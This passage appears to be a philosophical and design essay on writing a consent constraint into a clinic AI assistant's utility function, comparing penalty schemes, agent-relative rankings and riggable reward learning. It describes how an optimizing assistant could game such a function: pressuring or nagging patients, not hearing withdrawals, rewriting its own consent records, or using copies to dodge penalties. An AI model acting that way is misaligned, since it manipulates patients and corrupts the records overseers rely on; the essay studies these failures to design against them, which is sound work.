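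For the clinic, K should therefore cover more than the harm to the patient whose records were released. Other patients who hear about the release may stop confiding in their doctors. This supports a larger K, and perhaps one that isn't recalculated for each patient, but not an infinite one.

Another remedy is to cap the total benefit. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a scheme in which each further headache adds less badness than the one before, so that the total never passes a fixed limit. Suppose that one unauthorised sending would help many people, and that the utility function assigns 10 to helping the first person, 5 to the second, 2.5 to the third and so on. The total stays below 20, so a penalty of K = 100 outweighs it however many people benefit. An assistant that cannot ask for consent will also never send when it thinks the chance that consent is missing is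 above 20%. Smith objects that the scheme values some people's wellbeing less than others', and in this example the tenth person helped would count for only about 0.02. That is a serious fault in a theory of what is good, but a designer who only wants to stop convenience from justifying breaches of consent might accept it.

### Infinite penalties

An infinite K reproduces an absolute rule as long as the assistant knows whether it has consent. It fails if the assistant has any doubt, because an infinite penalty multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Sending the records scores minus infinity whether q is 99%, 1% or one in a billion.

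An assistant with this function would never send anything. Even after a clear yes over the telephone, there is some chance that the speaker was the patient's sister. Not sending the records carries no such risk, so it always has higher expected utility.

The function also cannot distinguish a large risk from a small one. In Smith's example, a patient will die without treatment, and each of three medicines would cure him but might trigger a fatal reaction, with probabilities 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should choose the third, but if a death has infinite disvalue, all three score minus infinity. Expected utility theory permits any option that ties for the highest score, so it permits the first medicine. The clinic would have the same problem if even the nightly backup had a tiny chance of forwarding files to the specialist. Every option would then score minus infinity, so the function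 would permit sending the records after a flat refusal.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that if an act is wrong whenever it has any chance of breaking an absolute rule, nearly every act is wrong, because there is always some chance that it breaks a promise the agent has forgotten. He calls this standard zero risk tolerance. At the other extreme, maximal risk tolerance, the rule applies only when the agent is certain of breaking it, so it never applies in practice. Even a patient who says "no" may have misheard the question, so the assistant would never be certain that it lacked consent.

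### Lexical penalties

A lexical penalty avoids the ties. One requirement is lexically prior to another if upholding it takes precedence over avoiding any number of violations of the other. The assistant prefers the option with the lower probability of a breach, and compares ordinary scores, without K, only if those probabilities are equal.

| Option | Probability of a breach | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
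| Send now | q | 10 |
| Ask again | 0 | 9 − 10q |
| Drop the matter | 0 | 0 |

This works well for the ambiguous reply. The assistant never sends while it has any doubt, asks again until q reaches 0.9, and can tell a 1% risk from a 99% risk. Martin Peterson, who also consequentializes, has proposed using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. An infinite hyperreal penalty gives the same choices as the table, because 1% of it is smaller than 99% of it and any positive fraction of it exceeds every ordinary gain.

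The good result depends on the second question removing all doubt. If a doubt of one in ten thousand remains, dropping the referral has the lower probability of a breach, so the assistant drops it, whether the referral is worth 10 or 10 million. If the clinic forbids dropping it, the assistant chooses the option with the smallest risk of a breach, however bad that option is in other ways. If one way to send the records has a 0.0100% chance of a breach and another has a 0.0099% chance but takes a month longer, it chooses the second even if the patient needs treatment this week.

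This behaviour breaks the continuity axiom, one of the conditions expected utility theory uses to derive numerical utilities. The axiom requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. In the records case, the best outcome is sending with consent (10), the middle one is dropping the matter (0), and the worst is sending without consent (−90 at K = 100). With these values, a gamble with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst averages 0, the same as dropping the matter. Under a lexical penalty no such gamble exists, because any chance of a breach makes the gamble worse than dropping the matter, and removing that chance leaves only sending with consent, which is better.

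A single finite number for each outcome can represent preferences that satisfy continuity and the other axioms of expected utility. A lexical penalty violates continuity, so it cannot be a utility function over histories in the ordinary sense. A designer can still assign numbers that put the histories in the right order, but the averages of those numbers won't rank gambles correctly, and an assistant that is unsure about consent is always choosing among gambles.

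Smith is not much troubled by losing the axiom. He doubts that every sound account of value must satisfy it, since many people think that nobody should risk a grave harm for a minor benefit, whatever the odds. Many people do seem to think about consent this way, but the view is harder to defend when the harm is a somewhat unlikely breach and the benefit is a patient's treatment.

Smith's own repair, which builds on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, keeps the two numbers and lets the agent ignore risks that are small enough. It is hard to define "small enough" without undermining the rest of the theory, and he proposes to measure it by how abnormal the bad outcome would be instead of how improbable. It would be abnormal for a signed and witnessed agreement to turn out to be a forgery, but not for "do whatever you think best" to turn out to mean no, even if patients rarely mean no by it. On this test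 the assistant could ignore the first risk but not the second, even if q were the same for both. This matches ordinary judgment better than any single value of K does, although a program would need some way to tell what is normal.

### Risk thresholds

The simplest compromise is to apply the absolute rule only above a fixed level of risk. Jackson and M. Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this idea on a case where a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him defends the ten if he means to kill them, but if he doesn't know he is endangering them, he is innocent, and an absolutist holds that nobody may kill an innocent person. The onlookers cannot be sure which is true.

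On the threshold view, an agent may shoot a man if confident enough that he is guilty. Jackson and Smith object that such thresholds fail when acts combine, and Huemer develops the objection into the principle that two rights don't make a wrong. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, then doing both should be permissible.

Thresholds for consent easily violate the principle. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a breach, and two patients have each given a reply with q = 0.8%. The assistant may send either patient's records alone, but not both, because the chance of at least one breach would then be 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. Courts that apply any standard of proof short of certainty for long enough will punish some innocent people, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that knowingly punishing the innocent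 is always wrong.

A finite penalty avoids the paradox because expected scores add up. At K = 100, and with no chance to ask again, each sending has an expected score of 9.2 and the pair has 18.4, so if each is worth doing, both are. But the same penalty makes every sending worth doing in the case with 10,000 patients, despite the 80 breaches. People who find that total unacceptable may prefer a cap on expected breaches over the whole year, which differs from a threshold on each act.

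Some absolutists try to remove the uncertainty by applying the rule to something the agent can be sure of. The doctrine of double effect, for example, forbids intentionally harming the innocent but not harming them as a side effect, and a bomber pilot may know what he intends even if he does not know whom he will hit. Huemer reports Jackson and Smith's reply that people can't be absolutely certain even of their own intentions. Huemer thinks a stronger reply is that an agent may fully intend to harm someone without knowing whether that person is innocent. The same problem arises with consent, because the assistant knows that it intends to send the records but does not know whether she has agreed.

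Schroeder offers a different defense of deontologists. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how deontologists would rank a "mixed act", one that might satisfy an obligation or might turn out to be morally neutral, and they see drawing attention to such questions as a benefit of consequentializing. Schroeder answers that the question may not arise for a Kantian. A Kantian evaluates the agent's maxim, the principle she acts on, and a maxim either meets the obligation or fails to.

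His point is more convincing for lying than for consent. A liar normally knows that she is lying, but whether records were sent with consent depends partly on what someone else did. A Kantian could reply that the right maxim is to send records only on good grounds for believing the patient has agreed. Then the assistant can know whether it has followed the maxim. But someone still has to decide how good the grounds must be, and whether they may be weaker when the patient is in danger and nobody can reach her.

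### Lazar's case for decision theory

*In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) considers how deontologists should decide about killing when the facts are uncertain. Seth Lazar argues that a threshold modelled on "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles, and that fitting deontology into decision theory is much more promising. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his method, he first consequentializes his theory's verdicts for cases where the agent knows all the facts, then applies decision theory to get verdicts for cases where the agent doesn't. Schroeder doubts most pragmatic arguments for consequentializing, but finds this one more promising because it serves a limited purpose.

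The ambiguous reply supports Lazar in one respect. The consent rule forbids sending without valid agreement, but by itself it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when it is unsure whether it has that agreement. Under the utility function, the assistant should ask again unless the doubt is very small or very large, which is sensible.

The trouble comes with the first step, because the verdicts for clear cases do not settle what K is.

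| K | After a clear yes | After a clear no | After an unclear reply, sends if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Sends | Stops | 1/2 |
| 100 | Sends | Stops | 1/90 |
| 1,010 | Sends | Stops | 1/1,000 |

All three functions reproduce the rule perfectly when the assistant knows whether it has consent, but they disagree widely when it does not. Decision theory takes K as given, so it provides no basis for choosing among them.

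Some rules do determine K. Suppose the clinic's policy allowed staff to override a refusal once the benefit reached 100, perhaps to contain an outbreak. This settles a case with no uncertainty about consent and sets K at 100, which gives the limit of 1/90. Lazar's method therefore works as described for a constraint that can be overridden when the benefit is large enough. A strict consent rule can never be overridden, so it is compatible with every K larger than the gain. If the gain has no upper limit, only an infinite or lexical penalty fits.

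A designer with a strict rule must also judge at least one doubtful case, such as how unsure the assistant may be before it must ask. Decision theory then extends that judgment to other cases, where the designer can check whether it still looks right. At K = 100, for example, if nobody could reach the patient, the assistant would send an urgent referral worth 50 whenever consent was more likely than not. If the clinic thinks that is reckless, it can raise K to 1,000, which lowers the tolerated doubt for that referral to 5%. But the assistant will then ask ordinary patients a second question whenever their reply leaves more than about 0.1% doubt.

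## Deciding whose violations count, and at what time

In the cases so far, no breach counted by V(h) affected another. A real clinic has many patients and runs several systems, and occasionally one breach would prevent others. The designer then has to decide whose breaches to count and whether a breach next week counts today. K stays at 100 throughout.

### Side constraints and the "utilitarianism of rights"

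In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the goal of minimizing rights violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", because it would require an agent to violate one person's rights whenever that prevented enough violations elsewhere. Nozick thought rights were side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, quotes Nozick's reason that nobody may use a person for other ends "without their consent".

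Valuing consent doesn't have to mean minimizing breaches of it. In *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, Hurley grants for the sake of argument that an outcome with one breach is better than an outcome with two, but denies that anyone must therefore bring about the better one. People value not being used without their agreement, even for a good cause. That value limits how anyone may improve outcomes, and including it in the ranking of outcomes doesn't remove the limit.

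Suppose the clinic's security software blocks all outgoing transfers for a week whenever it detects that records were sent without consent. The billing and appointment systems are about to send two other patients' records without consent. The assistant can't warn anybody in time, but it can trigger the block by sending its own patient's records to the specialist, although that patient has just refused. The consent rule forbids this because the patient's refusal applies regardless of what the other systems do.

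The later breaches could also be the assistant's own. Suppose a faulty update on Wednesday will make it mistake refusals for agreement, so that it sends two patients' records against their wishes unless it triggers the block on Monday. The example depends on the fault, because without it the assistant could refrain on both days. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, a revised version of his paper, Portmore points out that an agent who can refrain both today and tomorrow should do so, which means refraining today.

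### Four ways of counting breaches

The table compares four ways to write the penalty. The scores include only this penalty, not the 10 for sending or the 1 for asking. The better score in each pair is in bold.

| What costs 100 | Others' breaches: trigger block | Others' breaches: refrain | Own later breaches: trigger block | Own later breaches: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each breach by anyone | **−100** | −200 | **−100** | −200 |
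| Each breach by the assistant | −100 | **0** | **−100** | −200 |
| Any number of breaches by the assistant, once | −100 | **0** | −100 | −100 |
| A breach in the present act | −100 | **0** | −100 | **0** |

A utility function that subtracts K for every breach, whoever commits it, is a utilitarianism of rights. The assistant will send the records of a patient who has refused if that prevents two breaches by others, because the total penalty is then K instead of 2K. Raising K doesn't help, because K is always less than 2K.

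Counting only the assistant's own breaches solves that problem, but on Monday the assistant is again comparing K with 2K, so it triggers the block. Some people may think this is correct. Portmore discusses Joe, who has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week but can help only Mark or the other two. Most people think he should help Bill and Frank. Hardly anyone thinks Joe should break his promise to Mark so that someone else, David, can keep promises to Bill and Frank. For promises, then, it seems right for an agent to minimize his own violations over time but not other people's.

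Consent seems importantly different to me because of how the assistant treats Monday's patient. Joe has to let somebody down because his promises conflict, whereas the assistant would be using one patient's records as a tool to protect two others. Portmore's own theory generally forbids that, because he thinks an agent should prioritize not treating someone as a mere means now over preventing some of the agent's own later wrongs.

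A designer who takes Jilk's set of Good histories literally might apply a single penalty of 100 to any history outside the set, however many breaches it contains. On Monday the penalties then tie, and the 10s for sending break the tie in favour of the two later breaches, because they earn twice as much. The worse problem is that after the first breach, every further sending without consent earns 10 and adds no penalty, so one accident on a Monday morning would leave the assistant with no reason to ask anybody for the rest of the week. With more than 20 patients, the assistant does better by ignoring consent from the start, because sending n patients' records without asking scores 10n − 100, while asking each patient and respecting the answer averages 5n.

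Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, finds a similar fault in the simplest wording of a constraint, "Each agent must not break promises." In his example, Sylvia can keep either her promise to César or her promises to Asha and Beth. Both options violate the rule, but so does breaking all three promises, so the rule gives her no reason to keep as many as she can.

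A utility function that penalizes only a breach in the present act gives the same result as the constraint in both cases. On Monday, triggering the block carries a penalty of 100, and Wednesday's breaches carry no penalty yet.

### A function that changes from day to day

The drawback is that the assistant no longer has one utility function. Its function on each day penalizes that day's breaches, so its Monday and Wednesday functions rank the same pair of histories differently.

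| History | Monday's function | Wednesday's function |
|---|---|---|
| One breach on Monday, none on Wednesday | −100 | 0 |
| None on Monday, two on Wednesday | 0 | −200 |

A ranking that changes with the moment in this way is time-relative. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) notes that a constraint against killing must be both agent-relative and time-relative if it is to forbid killing in order to prevent one's own killings at other times.

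Ordinary training methods make time-relative penalties hard to implement. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 from the reward at each step in which the assistant commits a breach. Training adds up the rewards over the whole episode, so the assistant ends up minimizing its own breaches over time, even though each penalty seems to apply only to the present act.

Discounting later rewards can imitate a time-relative charge within a single function. If rewards shrink by a tenth at each step, two breaches seven steps away weigh less than one breach now, so the assistant refrains. But it still breaches now to prevent two that are six or fewer steps away. For it to refrain when the two would come at the next step, rewards must shrink by more than half per step. For it to refrain when one breach now would prevent ten at the next step, they must shrink by more than nine-tenths per step. Asking now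 and sending at the next step then averages less than −1 + 0.1 × 6 = −0.4, so the assistant never asks anyone for consent.

A time-relative charge also doesn't make the assistant take precautions. In Hammerton's example, someone can ensure that she keeps next week's promise by doing a small, easy task today. A rule about only the present moment doesn't require the task. Similarly, if the assistant could have the faulty update postponed, but doing so lowered utility by 1, Monday's function would rank doing nothing (0) above postponing the update (−1). To fix this, Hammerton adds a rule that the agent must minimize her own violations over time, and gives the rule about the present lexical priority over it.

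The designer also has to decide when a breach happens. Suppose V counts a breach when the records leave the clinic. On Monday the assistant could schedule a transfer for Wednesday and incur no penalty on either day, because nothing leaves on Monday and the assistant does nothing on Wednesday. The penalty should therefore apply when the assistant takes the action that causes the transfer.

This choice also settles a case that critics have used against agent-relative theories. Frances Kamm imagines a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots someone else and puts the body over it. If his task is to minimize his own killings, he should shoot. Portmore replies that the man should minimize treating people as mere means. He has already treated the five that way by planting the bomb, and shooting would add a sixth. In the clinic, suppose the assistant has already queued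 two sendings without consent and can stop them only by triggering the block. If the designer counts departures, the assistant triggers the block, because one breach is better than two. If the designer counts the acts that set sendings in motion, there have already been two, and triggering the block would make three.

If the utility function penalizes the assistant only for setting a breach in motion, the assistant has no reason to cancel the queue, even when one harmless command would do it. Adding a second, smaller penalty fixes this and also gives the assistant a reason to take precautions. Suppose the function subtracts 20 for each patient whose records go out without consent, whoever sent them and whenever, in addition to the 100 it subtracts for a breach in the present act. Postponing the update then loses 1 but avoids a loss of 40. Triggering the block loses 120, while refraining loses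 40, so the assistant refrains. It would trigger the block only to protect more than six patients.

Portmore's theory, which he calls Kantsequentialism, has roughly this shape. It gives the end of not treating anyone as a mere means a general priority that large numbers can outweigh. He suggests that preventing hundreds of murders by others, or dozens of one's own in the future, might justify committing one now. A clinic that accepts no such threshold needs a lexical or infinite penalty, which causes the problem with uncertain consent described above.

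### The case for agent-relative rankings

Three of the four charges ignore breaches by other systems. A single ranking shared by every system can't give them all the same effect. Suppose every system's function charges 300 for the assistant's breaches and 100 for anyone else's. The assistant would refuse to breach consent to stop two breaches by the billing system, but the billing system would breach once to stop the assistant from breaching once, since 100 is less than 300. Mark Schroeder's *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007) makes this point with three men, Franz, Hans and Jens. (He is not the Schroeder who wrote *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*.) None of them may murder to stop the other two from murdering, so a single ranking would have to make a murder by each man worse than murders by both of the others, which is impossible.

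Amartya Sen's solution was to let the ranking depend on who is doing the evaluating. In a passage that Mark Schroeder quotes, Sen asks why Othello, who killed Desdemona, should have to value that state of affairs exactly as an uninvolved person would. An agent-relative ranking gives each agent its own ordering of the same outcomes. In the clinic, the assistant's function charges for the assistant's breaches and the billing system's function for the billing system's. (Brown's requirement of a single ranking for all agents excludes this solution.)

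Portmore argues for such rankings on the ground that agents have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, an idea he takes from Bernard Williams. He also thinks this idea makes constraints easier to understand. If the only goal an agent should have were to reduce the total number of broken promises, it would be puzzling that she may not break one promise to prevent two others from being broken. Her refusal makes sense if keeping her own promises is also one of her goals.

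Some philosophers find this self-indulgent. Howard, whom Portmore quotes, says the theory rests on a "self-centered preference to keep your own hands clean" and overlooks what the agent owes the victim. Portmore answers with a case in which you have given one man a double dose of poison and Yasmin has given two other men a single dose each. You have enough antidote to save either your victim or both of hers. If your concern were to keep your hands clean, you would save your own victim. Portmore's theory allows you to save the two, because you have already treated your victim as a mere means and giving him the antidote would not change that.

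I think this reply works, and it applies directly to the assistant. Suppose the assistant and the billing system have both sent records wrongly, and there is time to recall either one patient's records or two patients' records. The assistant should recall the two patients' records, regardless of which system made the mistake. The penalty of 20 for each exposed patient produces that result.

Portmore's constraint, however, is weaker than the clinic's rule. On his account, a person who hasn't consented is treated as a mere means only if she could reasonably refuse. She could, for instance, if she threatens nobody and has at least as much at stake as anyone else. The patient whose records would trigger the block has as much at stake as each of the other two, so she could reasonably refuse. If a stranger would die unless the assistant sent the patient's records, she probably couldn't. Sending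 them would then not treat her as a mere means, but the clinic's rule forbids it in both cases.

### What "good relative to the assistant" means

Mark Schroeder accepts that agent-relative rankings have the right form to reproduce constraints, but he objects that nobody has explained what they rank. Ordinary consequentialism appeals to people because of the thought that it can't be wrong to do what is best. Agent-relative theories say instead that each agent should do what is best *relative to* that agent. Schroeder argues that this phrase is a theorist's invention with no clear meaning in ordinary English.

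"Good relative to" an agent doesn't mean "good for" her. Keeping a promise may be bad for her, and the theory still has to rank keeping it as better relative to her. Mark Schroeder says that if the phrase gets all its meaning from the theory, the theory might as well require each agent to do what is most "orange-relative-to" her. This "orangeology" would give the same verdicts, and nobody would find it compelling.

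According to Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, James Dreier accepts that goodness relative to a person is a theoretical notion. "Electron" is a theoretical term too, and physicists understand it through its role in their theories. *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* offers a different reply, that what is good relative to a person is what is good from that person's point of view. Schuessler thinks a merely personal point of view is too weak to support a constraint, since the prohibition on lying binds even people who see nothing wrong with lying.

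Mark Schroeder's objection seems to me serious for Portmore, who wants the consequentialist version of a theory to be more attractive than the original. A designer doesn't need the 100 to measure goodness, but the objection still matters in practice. If each system's score only serves to produce that system's verdicts, the scores don't measure a common quantity, so a manager can't meaningfully add them up. Someone who totals the scores of the assistant, the billing system and the appointments system, and then tunes all three to raise the total, is counting everyone's breaches again.

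### Constraints without relativity

Dougherty argues that constraints don't need relative rankings. He asks what a bystander should hope for when an agent is about to kill one person to prevent two killings. A deontologist can say that the bystander, too, should want the agent not to do it. Everyone then has the same aim, which is that nobody kills to prevent more killings by others. Dougherty likes that people would share a moral vision, and he points out that the agent can no longer be accused of just wanting to keep their own hands clean, because everyone else wants the same thing.

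Dougherty also shows how to turn this into a ranking. If one killing prevents two others, the outcome with one killing ranks below the outcome with two. He doesn't believe this principle is correct, but he doesn't think it is "off the wall" either. He needs it only to show that a theory with a single ranking for everyone can agree with a deontologist.

Kieran Setiya reaches a similar conclusion in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018). He defines consequentialism by two theses, which *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) sets out. The first is that an agent should choose the action whose consequences she should prefer, and the second is that what she should prefer doesn't depend on which person she is. On his view, a consequentialist can hold both and still refuse to kill one person to prevent more killings, because everyone should prefer that she refuse.

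This approach would give the clinic a single function for every system and every day. Suppose the penalty for a breach that prevents two others is 250 instead of 100. The assistant then refrains in both of the cases above, since 250 is more than 200. If it triggers the block and the block fails, three patients' records go out, at the ordinary total penalty of 300. Any penalty that deters the assistant must be above 200, so a successful block, which protects two patients, scores better than a failed one by less than the ordinary penalty for a single breach. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) mentions a related argument, that constraints end up trivializing killing. The post rejects one way of avoiding this result, which is to say that the agent should keep to the constraint while bystanders should hope that she breaks it.

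The designer could also add the extra 150 to failed attempts, which would raise the penalty for the failure to 450. But then the penalty for the same three releases would be 300 or 450 depending on why the assistant acted.

A function over histories also misses the two breaches that the assistant prevented, which are not in the history because they never happened. The clinic's log would contain one sending without consent and a week-long block. To determine that the sending deserved the higher penalty, the function would need a forecast of what the other systems would otherwise have done, or a record of the assistant's purpose.

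Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*, argue that Setiya's account misses some features of constraints. Portmore objects that if no one may break a promise to prevent other broken promises, Joe may not break his promise to Mark even to keep his promises to Bill and Frank. I think a defender could plausibly reply that promises work differently from killing, but then the two need different explanations.

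### An assistant that runs as many copies

When a person says "my own violations", the meaning is usually clear. But a clinic may run 500 copies of the same AI assistant at once, each talking to a different patient, and replace the underlying model every few months. The assistant's "own violations" could then mean those of one copy, of all the copies together, or of everything the clinic operates.

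If the designer treats all the copies as one agent and counts its breaches over time, the copies treat one another as the systems in Nozick's case would. A copy sends its patient's records to stop two other copies from breaching consent. Identical copies also tend to make identical choices. If ten of them notice the same two pending breaches at once, and each concludes that one breach is better than two, all ten send their patients' records. If there is instead a single penalty for any number of breaches, a mistake by one copy would remove the deterrent for the other 499.

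If each copy counts only its own breaches, it can start another copy and tell that copy to send the records. To close this loophole, the designer has to count a copy as committing a breach when it instructs another system to commit one. The rule about setting a sending in motion already covers this.

Updates raise the same question over time. In the Wednesday case, if the updated assistant is the same agent as Monday's, a function that counts an agent's own breaches over time favours triggering the block, with a penalty of 100 instead of 200 for refraining. If the update installs a different model that counts as a new agent, the same function favours refraining, with a penalty of 0 instead of 100 for triggering. The verdict on a patient's records shouldn't depend on whether an updated model is still the same assistant. Penalising only the present act avoids the question, because it requires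 knowing only which copy is acting now, and the clinic's logs can usually show that.

Schuessler's alternative to agent-relative value fits the copies well. He thinks truthfulness has the same value whoever tells the truth, but people differ in whose conduct they are accountable for. Everyone has some reason to promote other people's truthfulness, but a person who could have stopped others from lying only by lying herself isn't accountable for their lies. In the clinic, every copy's utility function can include the penalty of 20 for each exposed patient, and each copy also has its own penalty of 100 for what it does itself.

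The clinic is responsible for what every copy of its assistant does. A patient whose records are sent out without her consent will complain to the clinic and is unlikely to care which copy sent them. When a patient does consent, her consent covers every copy, since she gave it to the clinic's assistant and cannot tell the copies apart. The consent record should therefore name the assistant as a whole as the agent who may act, but the penalty of 100 applies only to the copy that acts without consent.

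## Checking how the function rewards getting a yes

The penalties in the earlier sections apply when the assistant sends records or starts a process that will send them. Before that, the assistant chooses whether, when, how often and in what words to ask the patient for consent, and its score depends on the answer. A capable optimizer will use all of these choices to raise its score. A designer can find the resulting problems in advance by working out which plan scores highest under each version of the rule.

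### A bonus and two penalties

Suppose the designer considers three versions. One adds 12 each time a patient says yes. Another subtracts K = 100 if the assistant sends records after a no. The third, the one in U(h), subtracts K = 100 if the assistant sends records without a yes. In all three, sending still adds 10, asking subtracts 1, and the patient agrees with probability 0.6.

| Plan | Bonus for each yes | Penalty after a no | Penalty without a yes |
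|---|---|---|---|
| Send without asking | 10 | **10** | −90 |
| Ask, then respect the answer | 12.2 | 5 | **5** |
| Ask, then send regardless | **16.2** | −31 | −31 |
| Ask with nothing to send | 6.2 | −1 | −1 |

The bonus rewards agreement even when nothing depends on it. Asking about a referral that doesn't exist yields an average of 0.6 × 12 − 1 = 6.2, so the assistant asks patients for permissions it will never use. Giving the bonus only once per permission doesn't help much, because the assistant can split one permission into several. Six separate questions, one for each pairing of three documents with two recipients, yield an average of 37.2, compared with 6.2 for one question covering everything. A smaller bonus helps, but asking still raises expected utility whenever the bonus exceeds 1 divided by the chance of a yes. That limit is about 1.67 for this patient and barely above 1 for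 someone who has just agreed and would agree again. The bonus also doesn't stop the assistant from sending documents after a refusal. Adding K to it would prevent this, but the assistant would still ask pointless questions.

If the function penalizes only sending after a no, never asking scores 10 and asking scores 5. Raising K makes no difference, because a patient whom nobody asks rarely gets the chance to refuse. The assistant even has a reason not to open an email from the patient with the subject line "My records", since reading it can only lower the score. Opt-out schemes have this form, and they protect people only if someone other than the beneficiary makes sure that opting out is easy.

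The penalty for sending without a yes removes both faults. A yes that the assistant can't use earns nothing, so a pointless question loses 1, and the patient's silence no longer counts as permission.

### What a yes is worth to the assistant

Under this third version, the assistant still gains 10 from a yes and nothing from a no. If pressing the patient raises the chance of agreement from 0.6 to 0.9, the average utility of asking rises from 5 to 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the assistant gains 3 on average by pressing her. The assistant might say that the specialist's appointments are nearly gone, call when she is tired, or leave out that she is free to refuse.

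Raising K to 1,000 doesn't change the gain of 3, because the assistant never breaks the rule as written. The gain also grows with the number of patients. A clinic with 10,000 referrals a year in effect rewards its assistant with 30,000 in utility for finding the wording that gets the most agreement, and the assistant can do this without any single conversation looking like pressure.

The function also rewards nagging. After a refusal, asking again raises the assistant's expected score whenever the chance of a yes is above 10%. Suppose the chance halves each time, from 60% to 30%, 15% and 7.5%. The assistant then asks up to three times. Compared with asking once, this raises the overall chance of agreement from 60% to about 76% and the average score from 5 to 5.94. The designer could subtract 5 points instead of 1 for any question that follows a clear refusal, and the assistant would then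 stop after the first no. The deduction should stay at 1 after an unclear reply, because a second question then protects the patient.

The assistant scores 10 less if the patient withdraws, so it may also score higher by not hearing a withdrawal. Suppose the patient agrees on Monday, the scans will be ready on Wednesday, and on Tuesday she leaves a voicemail that has a 20% chance of being a withdrawal. If the record changes only when the assistant listens, ignoring the message scores 10 and listening averages 8. The designer can fix this by making a withdrawal take effect when the patient leaves the message. Sending the scans without listening then averages 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so the assistant listens.

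The function can remove the reward for getting a yes by giving the same reward for a no. If the assistant also gets 10 for respecting a refusal, asking scores 9 whatever the patient says, so pressuring her gains nothing. But this brings back the problem with the bonus. When there is nothing to send, only a no gets the 10, so asking scores an average of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and the assistant would ask unnecessary questions to get refusals. The clinic would have to limit the reward for a no to referrals that a doctor has ordered. Even then, the assistant would have no reason to explain to the patient why the referral might help her.

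### Recording how she agreed

The more direct fix is to add a field to the consent record for how the patient came to agree. It would hold the wording of the question, what the assistant told her beforehand, how many times it had already asked and whether she knew she could refuse. An agreement covers what the assistant sends only if this field meets the clinic's standard. A yes obtained through pressure then counts as no agreement, and sending based on it reduces utility by 100.

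This works even if the clinic catches pressure only occasionally. If it detects a share d of cases, pressing the patient and sending when she agrees averages 0.9 × (10 − 100d) − 1, or 8 − 90d. Asking honestly averages 5. Pressing therefore scores higher only if d is below 1/30, or about 3%. At K = 12 the limit is about 28%, so here, unlike in the original function, a larger K helps.

The calculation assumes that someone other than the assistant fills in the field. An assistant that writes its own account of the conversation can describe pressure as explanation, which reduces d to almost zero. It would have an even stronger reason to change the recorded answer, since turning a no into a yes is worth the full 10. The clinic's telephone system should keep the recording, and the assistant should have read-only access to the record.

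The repair requires the designer to define valid consent inside the utility function. Previously, the word "validly" in the definition of a consent constraint covered this, and a person could apply it case by case. A program needs a rule for which sentences count as pressure. "The specialist can see you on Thursday" is something the patient needs to know. "Most patients agree" may be equally true, but its main effect is to push her. Both raise the chance of a yes. If the function treats anything that raises the chance as pressure, the assistant can't tell her what the referral is for, so her decision is less informed. If it lists forbidden phrases, the assistant will look for the most effective phrase that isn't on the list, because it gains 1 for every ten percentage points it adds to the chance of a yes. Singh's nine criteria for valid consent all raise this difficulty, and most of the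 rule's moral content ends up in the definition of valid consent rather than in K.

It is also unclear how far back the definition should reach. APA Blog's *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) discusses people who come to want what their society demands of them because someone who really has the approved preferences won't slip up and be punished. Because their society gives them little information, others absorb false beliefs about what makes a life valuable, and these beliefs shape their preferences. According to the post, we tend to regard consent based on such preferences as less than fully effective. A patient who learned as a child never to contradict a doctor may say yes to a neutral question. The clinic can't repair her upbringing, and a designer can reasonably hold the assistant answerable only for checking that she understands and for its own influence, though that influence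 may extend over years.

### Agents that can steer what they learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a general form of the problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. The running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child's reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask.

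Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with. The consent rule fits this definition if the patient's answer determines the value of sending, which is 10 after a yes and −90 after a no. With a 0.6 chance of a yes, the expected value of sending is 6 − 36 = −30. Pressure that raises the chance to 0.9 raises the expected value to 9 − 9 = 0. A process is uninfluenceable, a stronger condition than unriggable, if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover it but not affect it.

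The agents trained on a small grid with money to the north (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope to the south (worth 1 to a doctor), a parent on each side, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Two of the results match the faults of the bonus and of the penalty after a no.

- In one run the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker". It still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have got by going straight there. It needed her answer on record before the money counted.
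- In another, both parents would say "doctor". An agent that asked nobody kept a reward function halfway between the two careers, so it avoided both parents and took the money. By its own reckoning it scored 4.9, but by the correct reward function it scored −0.1.

In a third result, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, so the choice of which parent to ask did not change the expected reward function, and the process was unriggable. The mother's answer was the correct one, but the agent asked the father because he stood closer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but got 2.45, because the parents sometimes disagreed. Similarly, if a patient's son is just as likely as she is to say yes and answers the phone faster, an assistant that asks him has not raised the chance of a yes, but it has asked the wrong person. A test for pressure would not detect this, so the error has to be caught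 using the field in the record that names the person to ask.

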